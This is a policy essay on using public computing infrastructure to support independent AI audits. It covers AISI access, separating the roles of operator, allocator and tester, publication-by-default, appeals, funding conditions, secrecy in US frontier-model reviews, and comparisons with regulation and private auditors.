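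Europe could start with EuroHPC, an existing organisation that brings together the EU, 32 countries and three private partners (Davies and Vipra, 2024, *Mapping global approaches to public compute*). Its members have agreed to divide computing time by fixed shares, so they could reserve 1% or 2% for auditors without a new treaty.

American models would be harder to obtain. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the White House asked AI companies in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. News of the request came about three weeks after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without UK testing. The request lends some support to UK officials' suspicion that Washington influenced Anthropic's decision, but does not show that it preceded the release.

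If the US government hesitated over one close ally, it would probably hesitate more over a laboratory with 30 member states. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI could act as an honest broker between the two AI superpowers because it is outside both. A multinational laboratory might do this even better, but both superpowers would have to let it in. Conflict can also end scientific cooperation, as it did in 2024 when CERN stopped cooperating with Russia because of the war in Ukraine.

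### Separating the roles

Tan and colleagues propose keeping the organisations that provide infrastructure separate from those being evaluated. A stronger safeguard would also have different bodies run the machines, decide who gets time on them, and carry out the tests. A body that did all three could refuse time to a rival auditor, read the rival's test questions and publish only its own findings.

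The UK has separated some of these roles. Universities operate the machines, and AISI does not decide which outsiders may use them. However, UKRI shares that decision with the business department, which now also runs the Sovereign AI Unit. Political priorities can also influence who gets access. In one call for proposals, UKRI was particularly keen on projects that served the government's five missions, which included economic growth and safer streets. Reviewers might have disagreed about whether an audit of a police AI system that misidentified people would help or hinder the safer streets mission.

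A separate panel could allocate auditors' time without involving ministers or anyone with a stake in the company under audit. This would cost more, since each body would need its own staff and people who can test AI are scarce. It could also delay tests, so the panel would need permission to approve urgent ones first and review them afterwards.

Auditors also need a share of computing time that officials cannot cut when companies want more. This share should be a percentage rather than a fixed number of hours. If the UK expands its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, as planned, a fixed number of hours that makes up 1% of capacity today would make up only 0.05% by then. Researchers could use the auditors' time when auditors didn't need it, so that chips wouldn't sit idle, provided they gave it back within a day.

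### Publication, appeals and long-term funding

If publication were the default, auditors would publish their results on a fixed date unless someone gave a good reason to wait. Google's Project Zero, which searches for software flaws, has a similar policy and normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. AI auditors might need longer delays for some results, such as instructions that would help someone build a weapon.

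Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors in an audit but not influence its conclusions. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would receive the full report, while the public might see a redacted version. An independent person should settle disputes over redactions. OpenAI had the power to remove any non-public information from METR's report on the Hugging Face breach, and a less cooperative company could use that power to hide its mistakes.

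Auditors also need someone to appeal to if the allocator rejects them, the operator suspends their account or a ministry delays their report. Appeals would have to be decided within days, because the time for testing before a release is so short. The appeals body could also publish the number of refusals and the reasons for them, so that outsiders could see whether proposals to test particular companies were refused unusually often. The UK government has promised a Compute Community Forum where users can influence what it buys, but an advisory forum cannot overturn a decision.

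A government can also get rid of an auditor it dislikes by letting its funding run out. After the 2024 election, the UK cancelled a supercomputer that Davies and Vipra say would have cost about £900 million. A year later it promised up to £750 million for a new one in Edinburgh. DSIT lasted less than three and a half years, shorter than the useful life of most supercomputers. The government's promise of multi-year funding should help, but a later government could break it. An independent trust that already had the money would be harder to defund.

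### Audit access as a condition of public money

Tan and colleagues suggest that public bodies should fund AI only if auditors get access to it. They also want public bodies to keep a copy of each model version, so that auditors can find out when a fault appeared.

The UK could write these conditions into its agreements with startups that receive public computing time. A company granted a million GPU-hours would have to preserve every version it released, let an approved auditor test each one with the safeguards off, and accept publication by default. At $1.50 per GPU-hour, the grant would be worth about $1.5 million, so many startups would probably agree. Outside auditors should be able to run these tests without the business department's permission, since the department may own part of the company.

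The same offer would not persuade the largest developers, which already have plenty of computing power. Government contracts would give the state more influence over them. Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring audits of the frontier AI that governments buy, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence. A company could still turn down a small contract to avoid an audit, and an army that already depended on the company's model would find it hard to insist on one.

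Tan and colleagues think public infrastructure could make the two deepest AI Assurance Levels a normal expectation. This is too optimistic for now, since both levels still needed research when Brundage and colleagues proposed them. Although a funder can demand a model's weights and training data, these levels also require monitoring equipment that nobody has finished developing.

### Secret rules in the United States

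More than two dozen groups signed the September 2026 letter asking the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The signers included Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for free markets, and the consumer group Public Citizen.

They argued that the government has a duty to explain how it reviews models, and that secrecy could strengthen the largest developers. The White House had shown the framework to a group of technology companies that mostly left out smaller and open-source ones. A company that knows the rules can prepare for a review, while its competitors have to guess. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has sued to obtain the document under the Freedom of Information Act.

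The administration could defend its secrecy on security grounds, though it has not done so publicly. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* points out that adversaries could learn from a published framework what the government checks and what it misses. If the tests covered attacks on power grids but not on water systems, a hostile state that knew this could concentrate on water, where the government would be less likely to know what a model could do.

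The article replies that the government could publish who reviews the models and how long a review takes while keeping the tests secret. That would help developers plan without telling attackers much, but the public still couldn't judge whether the tests were any good.

Someone independent would have to read the secret parts to do that. The UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation can see classified material and publishes reports on how the government uses its powers. A reviewer of AI testing could do the same, and report whether agencies had treated companies equally. In the United States, congressional committees that already handle secret intelligence could do this work. The groups behind the letter also wanted Congress to be involved.

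### Spying, surveillance and military use

Some agencies that test AI also have their own uses for it. The NSA, which decides which models the US framework covers, also breaks into foreign computers. If the NSA found a new software flaw in one of its tests, it might want to keep the flaw for its own use instead of telling the software's maker. In 2017 attackers used a leaked NSA tool to spread the WannaCry virus, which disrupted hospitals across England. A civilian evaluator with a duty to report flaws would reduce this conflict, and a judge could decide on exceptions.

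A government could also use public computers for surveillance, for example to match faces from street cameras or search welfare records for signs of fraud. Outside reviewers need to check such systems, but the ministry that runs them might not want to lend those reviewers its computer. In 2021, Rotterdam's independent audit office warned that the city's algorithm for choosing which welfare recipients to investigate could produce biased results. The city stopped using it that year. Audit offices with a guaranteed share of public computing time could test larger systems in the same way.

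Public computing time already supports companies with military customers. DataCentreNews UK reports that Cosine, a London startup, received computing time, which it values at millions of pounds, on the UK's public machines. Cosine focuses on defence, critical infrastructure and other regulated industries, and designs its coding software to run on a customer's own systems without an internet connection. This protects the customer's secrets but makes it very difficult for outsiders to scrutinise the software later. The government could therefore require an independent test before delivery.

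CERN's ban on military work would be hard to copy, because a bank and an army can use the same coding model. Publishing which projects have military customers would be more realistic. The government could also promise not to take auditors' time for military work except in a declared emergency.

### Whether regulation would do more

A law can apply to every company that sells AI in a country, while owning a supercomputer gives a government no power over any of them. For example, the European Commission can demand a closed model's weights regardless of who owns Europe's computers. On this view, a government that wants to hold AI companies to account should spend its money and political effort on inspectors and lawyers.

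Tan and colleagues agree that regulation is essential but say it does little to give people usable AI. This is a good argument for public AI services but a weaker one for public testing. A better argument for public testing is that inspectors without their own computers have to examine a model on the company's machines. Public infrastructure also lets researchers study open models and develop methods that inspectors can use later. But supporters of regulation are right that inspectors need the legal power to access a closed model before they can test it.

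Hyperdimensional's *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure* argues almost the opposite. It says that laws which try to dictate how a new, general technology turns out almost always fail, and that government should build useful things instead. It suggests public research computers, because companies may have learned things about controlling AI that they have not published. It favours one national programme over several state ones, since states would compete for scarce chips. More public research could uncover dangers that lawmakers don't know about, but it would not force any company to fix them.

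### Whether private auditors would do better

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors partly because governments may lack the expertise, capacity and agility to keep up with AI companies. A private firm can pay market salaries and doesn't have to stop work when a prime minister reorganises the government. Ball (2026) reports in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that, after DSIT's abolition, a consultant who works closely with the UK government expected to get nothing done before September or October at the earliest.

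AISI is evidence that a government can acquire the expertise. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it has attracted leading technical staff despite paying less than companies do. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use its testing software, Inspect. But few governments have acquired this expertise, so private auditors may still be the quickest option elsewhere.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri would combine the two. AISI would help set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, the UK's accreditation service would certify private firms that met them, and the government would hire from those firms. This could provide many more testers without expanding the government's staff.

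But AISI would also help those firms to grow, in an industry that the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. It would then promote the auditors while setting standards for them, much as DSIT promoted AI companies while testing their models. And if all the auditors used Inspect, one fault in it could affect all their results.

### Whether public projects are too slow and too easily captured

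Critics of public projects can point to many problems, including slow delivery. The AI supercomputer that the UK announced in June 2026 is due to start work in 2030, while Anthropic released four versions of Mythos between April and November 2026. Companies can also gain influence over public projects without breaking any rules. Davies and Vipra warn of "value capture", in which public investment mainly benefits private firms. Ball quotes Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, who listed deference to American technology companies and AI hype among DSIT's failings.

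Tan and colleagues call this concern valid and answer with public successes such as GPS and the Hubble telescope. They also cite CERN and the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, as evidence that institutions can resist capture. The consortium is a poor example because large technology companies pay to be members, and in 2017 it approved a copy-protection standard without the legal safeguards for security researchers that campaigners had requested. CERN is a better example, but companies have much less to gain from influencing particle physics than from influencing AI.

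Government slowness matters less for testing frontier models than for building them. A public evaluator can start with a share of an existing machine and rent more computing power as needed. Capture by industry is more serious, because a well-funded evaluator that avoids upsetting companies could reassure the public when it shouldn't.

### Whether public systems start with better values

Tan and colleagues argue that public bodies can build public values into AI from the outset, while regulators can only restrain what companies have already built. One of their examples is GPT-SW3, a Swedish model whose makers wanted to improve on ChatGPT's poor Swedish. A company might not have thought the Swedish market large enough to justify the work.

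Public ownership does not make a model safe, though. Tan and colleagues themselves say that open models are often less safe than closed ones, because safety work needs steady funding that many projects lack. Citizens also disagree about values, and a minister who controlled a public model's training could make its answers on immigration or taxes favour the governing party. Outsiders would need to be able to test that model too, and to publish their findings before the next election.
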